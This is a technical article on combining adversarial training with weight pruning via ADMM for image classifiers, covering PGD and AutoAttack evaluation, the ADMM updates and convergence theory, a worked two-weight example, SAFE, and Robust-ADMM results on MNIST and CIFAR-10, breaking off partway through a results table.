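# ADMM-based joint adversarial training and weight pruning

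## What adversarial training and pruning each demand of a network

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input. Weight pruning sets most of a neural network's weights to zero, so that the network needs less memory and, on suitable hardware, less computation. A classifier that runs in a car or on a phone may need both. Since 2019, several research groups have combined the two in one optimisation problem, in which they train the network against attacks with a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights. They solve this problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a technique from the 1970s. A simpler approach is to make the network robust first and prune it afterwards. The main question is how much robustness the joint methods keep at high sparsity compared with this simpler approach.

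### Threat model and adversarial training

A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers measure a network's resistance to such examples under a threat model, which specifies exactly what changes an attacker may make. Work on robust pruning mostly uses an L-infinity bound, which lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, ε is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

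Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within a given bound, and it means little unless both the attack and the bound are stated.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

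min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, θ the network's weights, L the loss and E the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss in that worst case. In practice, the training algorithm attacks a batch of images, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked batch. Danskin's theorem would justify this if the attack found the exact worst case and the loss were smooth. Neither condition holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

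For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within ε of the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now moved further than ε from its original value, the attack clips it back to the limit. That clipping is the projection, Π, and the whole cycle repeats for a set number of steps:

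x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

For CIFAR-10, the training attack took seven steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8. Every weight update therefore needed seven extra gradient computations, which is why adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. The resulting network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255. The same wide architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points even before pruning.

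### Why PGD can flatter a network

Measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. When they restarted it 100,000 times around single images, the final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weak points in PGD, one of which is its fixed step size, since a poor choice leaves the attack stuck at a mediocre loss.

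PGD can also fail because of the cross-entropy loss it usually maximises. When a network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its predictions, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large. One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.67% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 under an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

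That broader set is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a ratio of differences between output scores, which rescaling the scores cannot affect.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

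AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than ten percentage points in 13 of them. Plain adversarial training lost much less accuracy than that. The version of the 2017 CIFAR-10 network that they tested fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% at 8/255. AutoAttack has since become a common standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench lists an AutoAttack figure for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

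Pruning papers have been slow to adopt AutoAttack. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that the original papers reported AutoAttack results for only nine. It also reran several methods on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies in the original papers, measured with PGD, were mostly two to six points higher than the AutoAttack figures from the reruns. Part of that gap may come from retraining the networks, and some pairs differ slightly in sparsity. Still, many pruning methods differ by less than six points, so comparing a PGD result from one paper with an AutoAttack result from another cannot show which method is better.

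### Sparsity, and which weights to remove

Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. A network with p weights and sparsity s keeps p(1 − s) of them. Papers often give the share kept or a compression ratio instead, so 99% sparsity may appear as 1% kept or 100× compression.

Choosing the best weights to keep is a combinatorial problem that gradient descent cannot solve directly. The usual shortcut is to keep the weights of largest magnitude and set the rest to zero. This gives the set of weights nearest to the original that satisfies the limit on nonzero weights, so it is also a projection, this time in weight space.

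Pruning methods also differ in the units they remove. A convolutional layer with 64 filters, each holding 32 channels of 3 × 3 weights, has 18,432 weights. Unstructured pruning (some papers call it irregular) can zero any of them, so at 90% sparsity about 1,843 remain, scattered through the layer. At the same sparsity, filter pruning removes whole filters and leaves six of the 64, while column pruning removes the same position from every filter in the layer and leaves 28 of the 288 positions. Removing filters produces a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any machine, whereas scattered zeros bring little speedup without special hardware. But unstructured pruning has far more ways to reach the same sparsity and usually keeps more accuracy.

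Finally, a pruning method can impose the same sparsity on every layer (a uniform budget) or let some layers keep more weights than others while the total stays fixed (a per-layer budget). Piras and colleagues tested the effect of this choice using plain magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. At 99% sparsity, sharing the budget between layers with a rule that takes little compute raised robust accuracy from 30.04% to 36.98% for ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, and from 27.52% to 33.07% for VGG-16, an older 16-layer design. The optimiser did not change, so when a joint method and a rival use different kinds of budget, the difference in their results may come from the budget rather than from ADMM.

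### Prune-then-fine-tune

The sequential baseline adapts a recipe that Han and colleagues introduced in 2015 for ordinary networks:

1. Train a dense network adversarially.
2. Remove the weights of smallest magnitude until the network reaches the target sparsity, and hold them at zero from then on.
3. Train the remaining weights adversarially.

Some versions repeat the second and third steps, removing a portion of the weights each time. Piras and colleagues report that studies found negligible differences between repeating these steps and doing them once.

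The third step, fine-tuning, is necessary. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) pruned adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning the remaining weights. Almost all of the networks dropped to 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. Outperforming pruning without fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence for a joint method. A fair comparison fine-tunes the baseline and gives both methods the same starting network, the same layer budgets and a similar amount of training.

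The recipe's weakness is its second step, which chooses the weights to keep only once, based on their magnitudes in the dense network. Fine-tuning cannot revise that choice. The argument for joint methods is that the set of kept weights should be able to change while the network trains.

### Why the two aims compete

Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs a network of larger capacity than ordinary classification does. A straight line that separates two classes of points in a plane may still cut through some of the squares of allowed perturbations around those points, and a boundary that avoids every square has to bend much more. They tested the idea on MNIST by starting with a tiny convolutional network and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but after PGD training at ε = 0.3 they gave the same output for every image.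 For the same tiny design, Ye and colleagues report 98.25% clean accuracy after ordinary training, but 11.35% for both clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training, which is exactly the score from predicting "1" for every MNIST test image.

It is less clear that limited capacity is the cause. A narrow network may have too few weights to represent a robust boundary, or training may fail to find the right values for them. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of initialising the tiny network with three optimisers. Nearly every combination stuck at 11.35%, but one averaged 70.47% robust accuracy against PGD at ε = 0.3. So the network can represent a fairly robust classifier, and much of the difficulty is in training it to do so. This is encouraging for pruning, which starts from a large network that has already trained well.

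The second source of conflict is in the weights. Ye and colleagues plotted the weights of VGG-16 at full, half and quarter size after standard and adversarial training on CIFAR. The adversarially trained networks had fewer weights near zero, which are the ones magnitude pruning removes. They concluded that a robust network is probably harder to prune, and that pruning before adversarial training does not avoid the problem. The plots cover only one architecture, and small weights are not always dispensable, so they are weak evidence of how much a network can be pruned.

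Moderate pruning may do no harm. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, review an unpublished 2018 study by Wang and colleagues in which pruning less than half the weights of a PGD-trained network made it slightly more accurate and more robust. Two other studies in the review report that pruning improves robustness even without adversarial training, but their evidence is weaker because neither tested its networks with PGD. The reviewed studies more consistently find that beyond some critical compression, robust accuracy falls first and clean accuracy follows. There is no general theory of where that point lies, and *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still describes a comprehensive understanding of the interaction as lacking. High sparsity is where a better method could improve results.

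### ADMM pruning before adversarial training

ADMM pruning began with ordinary networks and ordinary accuracy. A short first version, *Systematic Weight Pruning of DNNs using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2018), appeared in February 2018. A fuller treatment followed in April from Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic DNN Weight Pruning Framework using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*. They posed pruning as a constrained problem:

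minimise f(W) subject to: layer i has at most lᵢ nonzero weights, for every i

where f is the usual training loss. Earlier work from 2016 had also applied ADMM to neural networks, but with a penalty that encouraged sparsity. A hard limit lets the user set the exact number of weights in each layer.

The procedure starts from a trained network. ADMM then alternates between training and projection, pulling the weights towards a sparse copy of themselves. Afterwards, a single pruning step keeps only the lᵢ largest weights in each layer, and the network is retrained once. This resembles prune-then-fine-tune, but adds the ADMM stage before pruning. During that stage, the weights due for removal shrink while the others adjust, and the selection of weights to remove can still change.

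On LeNet-5, a small network for MNIST, Zhang and colleagues reached 98.6% sparsity with no loss of accuracy. On AlexNet, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs, they reached 95.2% sparsity, and the correct label was still among the network's top five guesses for 80.2% of images. They cut the number of weights by factors of about 71 and 21, compared with 12 and 9 for the 2015 method of Han and colleagues. All of these accuracies were measured on clean images, without adversarial attacks.

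The scheme works with any loss that gradient descent can lower. In 2019 Ye and colleagues, a group that shared two members with the 2018 team, put the adversarial loss in place of f:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] subject to: layer i has at most lᵢ nonzero weights, for every i

The limit on nonzero weights and the projection that enforces it are the same as before. Only the training step changes, because each weight update now needs a PGD attack first.

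## How ADMM prunes a network while it is trained against attacks

ADMM keeps two copies of the weights so that it can handle the adversarial loss separately from the limit on nonzero weights. Training updates one copy to reduce the loss, and projection updates the other to meet the limit. A third set of numbers, the dual variable, tracks the difference between the copies and is used to bring them together.

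### Deriving the three updates

Write R(θ) for the adversarial loss (the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation), and let S be the set of all weight vectors that meet the sparsity limit. An indicator function g moves the limit into the objective. It equals 0 for weights inside S and +∞ for weights outside, so minimising R(θ) + g(θ) is the same problem as minimising R over S. The problem is no easier yet, since g jumps from 0 to infinity and has no useful gradient. Ye and colleagues therefore give g its own copy of the weights, z:

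minimise R(θ) + g(z) subject to θ = z

They turn this into an augmented Lagrangian, which adds two terms to the objective. One charges a price λ for each unit of disagreement between the copies. The other is a quadratic penalty, whose strength is the penalty weight ρ:

R(θ) + g(z) + λᵀ(θ − z) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z‖²

Completing the square merges the two added terms. If u = λ/ρ, they equal (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖² minus (ρ/2)‖u‖², and the subtracted part depends on neither θ nor z. The vector u is the scaled dual variable. ADMM minimises over θ with z fixed, then over z with θ fixed, and then raises the price wherever the copies still differ:

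1. θ ← the minimiser of R(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖²
2. z ← Π_S(θ + u), the point of S nearest to θ + u
3. u ← u + θ − z

The first update is adversarial training with one extra term, so on each attacked batch the optimiser uses the gradient ∇R(θ) + ρ(θ − z + u). The second update does not involve the loss and has an exact solution.

Each entry of θ + u can be treated as a weight's score. Projection copies the scores that are largest in magnitude into z and sets the rest of z to zero. The third update then sets u to zero for every kept weight and to the full score for every removed one. A removed weight's score is therefore the sum of all the values training has given it since the projection last kept it. If the loss keeps pushing that weight away from zero, its score grows. A larger score pulls the weight back harder in the next training update, but it may also exceed the score of the smallest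 kept weight, in which case the projection swaps the two.

### Projections for single weights, columns and filters

The form of Π_S depends on the units that the user wants to remove. The squared distance between a set of scores and a sparse copy is the sum of the squares of everything the copy sets to zero. The nearest copy is therefore the one that discards the units with the smallest sums of squares. Ye and colleagues give the rule for three kinds of pruning, applied to each layer separately:

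- For single weights, keep the entries of θ + u with the largest absolute values.
- For columns, add up the squares at the same position across all the filters of the layer, and keep the positions with the largest totals.
- For filters, add up the squares within each filter, and keep the filters with the largest totals.

Projection has to move the weights further when it prunes them in coarser units. For example, suppose a layer has two filters of two weights each, (3, 0) and (2, 2.5), and half the weights must go. Unstructured projection keeps the 3 and the 2.5 and discards weights whose squares sum to 4. Column projection keeps the first weight in each filter and discards weights whose squares sum to 6.25. Filter projection keeps the second filter and discards the first, whose squares sum to 9 and which contains the largest weight in the layer.

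Ye and colleagues set the same sparsity in every layer. ADMM does not require this, because each layer has its own set S and its own limit.

### The final prune, retraining and cost

After a limited number of iterations, θ is close to a sparse vector but seldom exactly sparse. The robust version therefore needs the same hard pruning and retraining as the 2018 framework for ordinary networks, but the retraining minimizes the adversarial loss.

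The algorithm that Ye and colleagues print returns θ right after the last dual update and does not list a hard prune or retraining. It also draws only one batch in each ADMM iteration, so with their setting of 30 iterations the network would see only 30 batches. In practice, each training update presumably covers many batches, since it is supposed to find a minimiser.

PGD accounts for most of the computation, as in any adversarial training. Ye and colleagues used 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, which required 11 and 41 gradient computations per batch. ADMM adds only two vectors the size of the network, one term in the gradient, and a sort at each projection.

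Most of the added computation comes from an extra round of training. Starting from a dense robust network, ADMM pruning needs two more rounds of adversarial training, one during ADMM and one after the hard prune. Prune-then-fine-tune needs only the second. Unless the baseline is also trained for the additional epochs, some of ADMM's advantage may come from longer training.

### A mismatch in the printed dual update

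Ye and colleagues mistakenly give the dual update as u ← u + ρ(θ − z) in both the preprint and the conference version. That rule is correct for the unscaled multiplier λ in their augmented Lagrangian, but their training and projection steps contain ‖θ − z + u‖², which is correct only for the scaled variable u = λ/ρ. The two conventions agree only when ρ = 1.

The difference matters because they set ρ to 0.001. Read literally, the printed rule moves u a thousand times more slowly than the scaled rule. Suppose the projection marks a weight for removal and the weight stays at w for 30 iterations. Under the scaled rule, u grows to 30w, and the pull towards zero grows from ρw to 31ρw. Under the printed rule, u reaches only 0.03w, and the pull ends at 1.03ρw. The dual variable would then do almost nothing, and the method would amount to adversarial training with a weak, nearly constant pull towards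 the latest projection.

A natural guess is that the programmers used the scaled rule and the notation was mixed up in the paper. The only way to confirm which rule produced the published results is to check the code that Ye and colleagues released.

### A two-weight example

A case small enough to work by hand shows what ρ does. Let a quadratic stand in for the robust loss:

R(θ) = ½(θ₁ − 1)² + 2(θ₂ − 0.8)²

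and let the limit allow one nonzero weight. The dense optimum is (1, 0.8). Magnitude pruning keeps θ₁ because it is larger, and the loss rises to 1.28. Fine-tuning cannot help, since θ₁ already has its best value. Keeping θ₂ instead gives (0, 0.8) and a loss of only 0.5. Although θ₂ is the smaller weight, the loss is four times as sharply curved in its direction, so removing it does more damage.

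For a quadratic, the training update has an exact solution:

θ₁ = (1 + ρ(z₁ − u₁)) / (1 + ρ)
θ₂ = (3.2 + ρ(z₂ − u₂)) / (4 + ρ)

Start ADMM from the choice that magnitude pruning makes, z = (1, 0), with u = (0, 0) and ρ = 2:

| Iteration | θ | θ + u before the dual update | z | u after the dual update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.533) | (1, 0.533) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.533) |
| 2 | (1, 0.356) | (1, 0.889) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.889) |
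| 3 | (1, 0.237) | (1, 1.126) | (0, 1.126) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (−0.333, 0.909) | (0.667, 0.909) | (0, 0.909) | (0.667, 0) |
| 5 | (−0.111, 0.836) | (0.556, 0.836) | (0, 0.836) | (0.556, 0) |

The projection removes θ₂ in the first two iterations. The pull towards zero shrinks θ₂ from 0.533 to 0.356 and then to 0.237, but its score is the sum of these values. At the third iteration the sum reaches 1.126 and exceeds the score of θ₁, so the projection keeps θ₂ and removes θ₁ instead. The later iterations converge to (0, 0.8), the best solution available.

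The timing of the hard prune also matters. After the third iteration, z has already switched but θ is still (1, 0.237), so hard-pruning θ then would keep the wrong weight. Hard-pruning it one iteration later would keep the right one.

With ρ = 1, ADMM does not converge. From the second iteration onwards, the projection switches which weight it keeps at every iteration, and θ ends up alternating between roughly (0, 0.914) and (1, 0.457). Whenever θ is near the first point, z equals (1, 0), so pruning θ and pruning z would keep different weights. With ρ = 10, the score of θ₂ rises only to 0.32, the projection never switches, and ADMM stays at (1, 0).

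The conditions for a fixed point explain all three outcomes. If u has stopped changing, then θ = z. The training update then requires ∇R(θ) + ρu = 0, or u = −∇R(θ)/ρ. For a kept weight u is zero, so the loss has no slope in that direction. For a removed weight, the size of u is the slope of the loss at zero divided by ρ. The projection confirms the current choice only if every kept weight outscores every removed one:

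smallest |θᵢ| among kept weights ≥ (1/ρ) × largest |∂R/∂θⱼ| among removed weights

At (0, 0.8) the slope in the removed direction has size 1, so the condition is 0.8 ≥ 1/ρ, or ρ ≥ 1.25. At (1, 0) the slope has size 3.2, so the condition is ρ ≥ 3.2. (At equality, the projection has a tie.) When ρ is below 1.25, neither solution is a fixed point, so ADMM has no solution to converge to. Between 1.25 and 3.2, only the better solution, (0, 0.8), is a fixed point. Above 3.2 both are, and which one ADMM reaches depends on the starting point.

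These thresholds apply only to this quadratic. For a network, ρ has to be judged against the slopes of the loss and the sizes of the weights. For example, if the smallest kept weight is 0.01 and ρ is 0.001, ADMM can converge only to a point where the slope for every removed weight is at most 0.00001. Using the dual update as printed would not change the fixed points, because u still stops changing only when θ = z, but u would need far more than 30 iterations to reach one.

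### Whether ADMM merely inherits magnitude pruning

In *HYDRA*, which introduced a rival method, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) remark that the earlier ADMM methods for robust networks still rely on the magnitude heuristic. On this view, the ADMM methods assume that the smallest weights matter least, an assumption that comes from ordinary training and may fail under attack.

Unstructured projection keeps the largest entries of θ + u. Near a fixed point, a removed weight's entry in θ + u is the slope of the loss divided by ρ, so the adversarial loss influences which weights are kept. In the two-weight example with ρ = 2, ADMM starts with the same choice as magnitude pruning and later reverses it.

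With ρ = 10, however, the remark holds exactly. As ρ grows, u shrinks towards zero and the ranking becomes one of plain magnitude. A dual variable that hardly moves has a similar effect. Under the printed update with ρ = 0.001, a removed weight could gain about 3% of its own size in 30 iterations, enough to change the ranking only when weights are nearly tied. The projection would still follow changes that training makes to θ, so it could revise its choice more often than one-shot pruning, but it would rank weights by magnitude alone. Whether Sehwag and colleagues are right about a given network therefore depends on ρ and on how the programmer wrote the dual update.

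The example also favors ADMM, because the larger weight in it is the less important one. If the larger weights in a trained network are mostly the more important ones, later projections will rarely change which weights are kept. One could measure this by counting the weights that enter or leave the kept set between the first projection and the last.

Ye and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the dual variable u helps. For a small network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, they replaced ADMM with proximal gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and immediately projects the result, without using u. They report that both this method and pruning after training failed when they pruned heavily, while ADMM did well in the same training time. They give no figures for this comparison.

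The fixed-point condition may explain the failure. With proximal gradient descent, a removed weight restarts from zero at every step. To replace a kept weight, it must outgrow that weight in a single step, whose size is the learning rate times the slope of the loss. The fixed points satisfy the same inequality as those of ADMM, with the learning rate in place of 1/ρ. Neural networks need small learning rates, so the first choice of which weights to keep is hard to change. ADMM can accumulate the push on a removed weight over many iterations, and it can use a small ρ without making the training steps larger.

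### What the convergence theorems cover

Ye and colleagues write that ADMM can reach a local optimum with a suitable ρ because the quadratic term is strongly convex. They cite a theorem from *Convergence Analysis of Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* by Hong, Luo and Razaviyayn (2014). The theorem covers problems split in the same way, where the loss on one copy of the variables may be non-convex and the other copy is constrained. Under the theorem, the gap between the copies shrinks to zero and every limit point is stationary, which roughly means that no small permitted change lowers the objective to first order.

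However, robust pruning violates at least two of the theorem's conditions. One is that the constraint set must be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A set defined by a limit on nonzero entries is generally not convex. For example, if the limit is one, the set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which has two nonzero entries.

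The theorem also requires the gradient of the loss to be Lipschitz, meaning that when the weights move, the gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. The adversarial loss is a maximum over perturbations, so it may not satisfy this. For example, take a linear classifier with loss −yθᵀx and label y = ±1. The worst L-infinity perturbation shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which adds ε(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …) to the loss. The slope of each absolute value jumps when its weight passes through zero, so no constant L can bound the change in the gradient. In this example, the kinks in the loss are at zero, which is where pruning puts weights. In a deep network, kinks can occur wherever two different perturbations both give the maximum loss, and the common ReLU activation also introduces kinks.

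The last condition is that ρ must be large enough to make the sum of the loss and the quadratic term strongly convex by a sufficient margin, not just the quadratic term alone. Hong and colleagues require ρ ≥ L and ργ > 2L², where L is the most the gradient of the loss can change per unit of distance in weight space, and γ is the smallest curvature of the objective in the training update. With ρ = 0.001, the first inequality would require L to be at most 0.001 for the adversarial loss, which would make that loss extremely flat for a neural network.

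*Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (Wang, Yin and Zeng, 2015) proves convergence for problems that can include a non-convex constraint set. The theorem lets one block of variables carry almost any lower semi-continuous function, including the indicator of a sparse set. The other block must have a Lipschitz gradient, and ρ must again be large. The subproblems can be solved inexactly if the errors have a finite sum. The adversarial loss still violates the Lipschitz condition, and a few epochs of stochastic training do not guarantee that the errors have a finite sum. The theorem also assumes that the objective grows without limit as the weights do, unless something else keeps the weights bounded. Cross-entropy alone does not guarantee this growth, but adding weight decay would.

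The order of the updates is another mismatch. Wang and colleagues update the smooth block last, just before the dual variable, as does the basic algorithm of Hong and colleagues. For pruning, that order would be z, θ, u, but Ye and colleagues use θ, z, u. The proofs need the training update to come directly before the dual update, because ∇R(θ) then equals −ρ times the new u, so u can change only as fast as the gradient does. This bound keeps the dual update from undoing the progress of the other two updates. A projection between training and the dual update breaks the equality. Changing the order would be easy in code and would not change the fixed points.

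Practical training also solves the first subproblem only locally, if at all. Harwood (2019), in *Analysis of the alternating direction method of multipliers for nonconvex problems*, proves local convergence while allowing non-convex constraint sets and local solutions of the subproblems. These assumptions are closer to practice, but the result is weaker than convergence from any starting point.

Even a theorem that applied exactly to robust pruning would give little guidance on which weights to keep. If a vector in S has the maximum number of nonzero weights, all nearby vectors in S have their nonzeros in the same positions. So a minimum found by training any fixed selection of weights is also a local optimum of the whole constrained problem. In the two-weight example, (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) are both local optima. A network pruned by magnitude and then fine-tuned to a minimum is also a local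 optimum.

Requiring a large ρ can even make a good selection less likely. In the example, L = 4 and γ = 1 + ρ, so the condition of Hong and colleagues becomes ρ(1 + ρ) > 32, or ρ above about 5.18. Both solutions are fixed points in that range, and an ADMM run that starts from magnitude pruning's choice keeps that choice. Hong and colleagues also analyse a variant that needs less computation because it replaces full minimisation with one gradient-like step, which is closer to how people train networks. Their guarantee for this variant requires ρ above 7L, or 28 in the example. ADMM can correct the selection when ρ is between 1.25 and 3.2, but neither guarantee covers those values.

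### SAFE: a min-max objective over the weights

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, apply ADMM to a related min-max problem. The inner maximum runs over small changes to the weights, and the images stay as they are:

minimise over θ in S: [ max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ r of f(θ + e) ]

where f is the ordinary training loss, e a change to the weights and r its largest permitted length. The aim is a flat minimum, where the loss hardly rises when the weights move, because earlier work had linked flatness to better accuracy on new data. Lee and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with one step of length r along the gradient. This takes two gradient computations per batch, compared with 11 for a ten-step PGD attack followed by a weight update.

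Lee and colleagues use three updates of the same form as those for robust pruning, with a consistently scaled dual update. They run the projection and the dual update once every fixed number of training steps. For image classifiers, they also raise the penalty weight ρ from zero to its target along a cosine curve, which slightly improved accuracy. The two-weight example suggests one possible reason: a small ρ lets the choice of which weights to keep change early on, and a large ρ fixes it later. After a final hard projection, they do no retraining and only recompute the statistics of the normalisation layers.

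SAFE's convergence result for a sparse constraint shows that a limit point is δ-stationary for the plain sparse problem, which omits the inner maximum. A point is δ-stationary if a projected gradient step of size 1/δ leaves it unchanged. This is the fixed-point condition derived above, with δ in place of ρ. The result assumes a smooth f, a large δ, and a radius r that shrinks fast enough during training for its total effect to stay finite. For the two-weight quadratic, δ must exceed about 5.66, and both solutions are δ-stationary at that value.

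An extension called SAFE⁺ is relevant to the criticism by Sehwag and colleagues because it changes how the projection measures distance. It gives each weight i an importance Pᵢ and ranks the weights by √Pᵢ times the absolute value of their score. Pᵢ can be the curvature of the loss. In the two-weight example, the curvatures are 1 and 4, so projecting the dense optimum (1, 0.8) compares 1 with 1.6 and keeps θ₂ immediately. The better solution becomes a fixed point for ρ above 0.625 and the worse one only above 6.4, so ADMM can settle only on the better one over a much wider range of ρ than with the unweighted projection. Lee and colleagues tested SAFE⁺ on language models, with importances based on each layer's inputs. The same projection could be used in adversarial training without any other change to ADMM, but the curvature would have to come from the adversarial loss.

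Lee and colleagues ran one test against attacks, comparing plain ADMM with SAFE on CIFAR-10. They used ResNet-20 networks trained without adversarial examples and measured robust accuracy under 10-step PGD with an L-infinity bound of 1/255. At 90% sparsity, robust accuracy was 49.8% with ADMM and 56.4% with SAFE. At 98%, both methods reached 43.3%, and at 99.5%, ADMM reached 23.3% and SAFE 29.5%. The largest reported gain, from 30.3% with ADMM to 43.7% with SAFE at 99% sparsity, may be a misprint. PGD under an L2 bound gave 32.7% for SAFE at that sparsity, while all other results for the two attacks are within 0.2 points of each other.

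Flatness in weight space seems to give a sparse network some resistance to very small perturbations. The test used a bound of 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255, and did not include an adversarially trained network, so it cannot show whether flatness would add anything to adversarial training at the usual bound.

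## Robust-ADMM in 2019: pruning wide networks down to narrow ones

Most of Ye and colleagues' 2019 experiments compare two ways of getting a small robust network. One is to train a wide network adversarially and prune it with ADMM, a method later papers call Robust-ADMM. The other is to train a narrow network from the start. Their comparison with prune-then-fine-tune is a better test of ADMM itself, but it appears only in an appendix and covers one network design on CIFAR-10.

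### Networks, attacks and training

Ye and colleagues used LeNet on MNIST, and LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A width factor w, set to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, multiplies the number of filters in every convolutional layer and units in every hidden fully connected layer. The two convolutional layers of the MNIST network have 2 and 4 filters at w = 1, and 32 and 64 at w = 16. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 have their standard widths at w = 16, so at w = 1 each layer has a sixteenth of the usual filters.

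On MNIST, PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it took 10 steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. The paper gives only one set of attack settings per dataset, so the test attack was presumably the same as the training attack. All robust accuracies in the main results were measured against PGD at these bounds.

The MNIST networks trained for 83 epochs and the CIFAR-10 networks for 300. According to earlier work on ordinary pruning, small networks often perform poorly only because they get too little training, so Ye and colleagues doubled the training time of any network whose loss was still falling at the end. They ran ADMM with ρ = 0.001 and 30 iterations for every pruned network.

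### What pruning "from 16 to 1" removes

The main results use filter pruning with the same ratio in every layer. Pruning from w = 16 to w = 1 keeps one filter in sixteen, so the pruned network should have the same layer widths as the w = 1 design.

Pruning from w = 16 to w = 1 leaves much less than a sixteenth of the parameters. When a layer loses a filter, the next layer loses the matching input channel, so the parameter count falls roughly with the square of the width. The largest layer of the MNIST network connects 3,136 inputs to 1,024 units at w = 16, with 3,211,264 weights. At w = 1 it connects 196 inputs to 64 units, with 12,544 weights, or 256 times fewer. *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports counts that fit the same rule for a 34-layer wide ResNet, which has 46,160,474 parameters at width 10 and 466,714 at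 width 1, a factor of 99. Cutting the width to a half, a quarter, an eighth or a sixteenth therefore gives a parameter sparsity of about 75%, 94%, 98.4% or 99.6%.

Ye and colleagues write that pruning a model by half reduces the size of each layer by half, but "size" could also mean the number of parameters. In that case, pruning from 16 to 1 would keep a sixteenth of the parameters and about a quarter of the filters. The result would be closer to a w = 4 network, so comparing it with a w = 1 network trained from scratch would be unfair.

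The results fit the first reading better. ResNets pruned to w = 1 from widths 2, 4, 8 and 16 all have robust accuracy between 37.8% and 38.0%, and their clean accuracies are within 0.4 points of each other. Under the second reading, the network pruned from width 16 would have eight times as many parameters as the one pruned from width 2, so such similar accuracies would be surprising.

In a ResNet, a shortcut adds each block's input to its output, so a channel disappears only if every layer that feeds the sum has dropped it. If the layers chose their filters independently, the pruned ResNets would be somewhat larger than true w = 1 networks. Ye and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, avoided the problem in their filter pruning by not pruning the shortcuts.

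### Pruned networks against narrow networks trained from scratch

Ye and colleagues report results for 30 combinations of network, starting width and target width. In 29 of them, the pruned network was more robust than a network of the target width trained from scratch. The table gives the most robust pruned network for each target.

| Network | Target w | From scratch, clean / robust (%) | Best pruned, clean / robust (%) | Pruned from |
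|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.31 / 92.16 | 8 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.31 / 93.93 | 8 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.87 / 94.77 | 16 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 8 | 98.85 / 93.51 | 99.01 / 95.44 | 16 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 53.30 / 32.41 | 4 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 55.03 / 33.29 | 62.10 / 35.55 | 16 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 65.01 / 36.30 | 70.59 / 37.93 | 16 |
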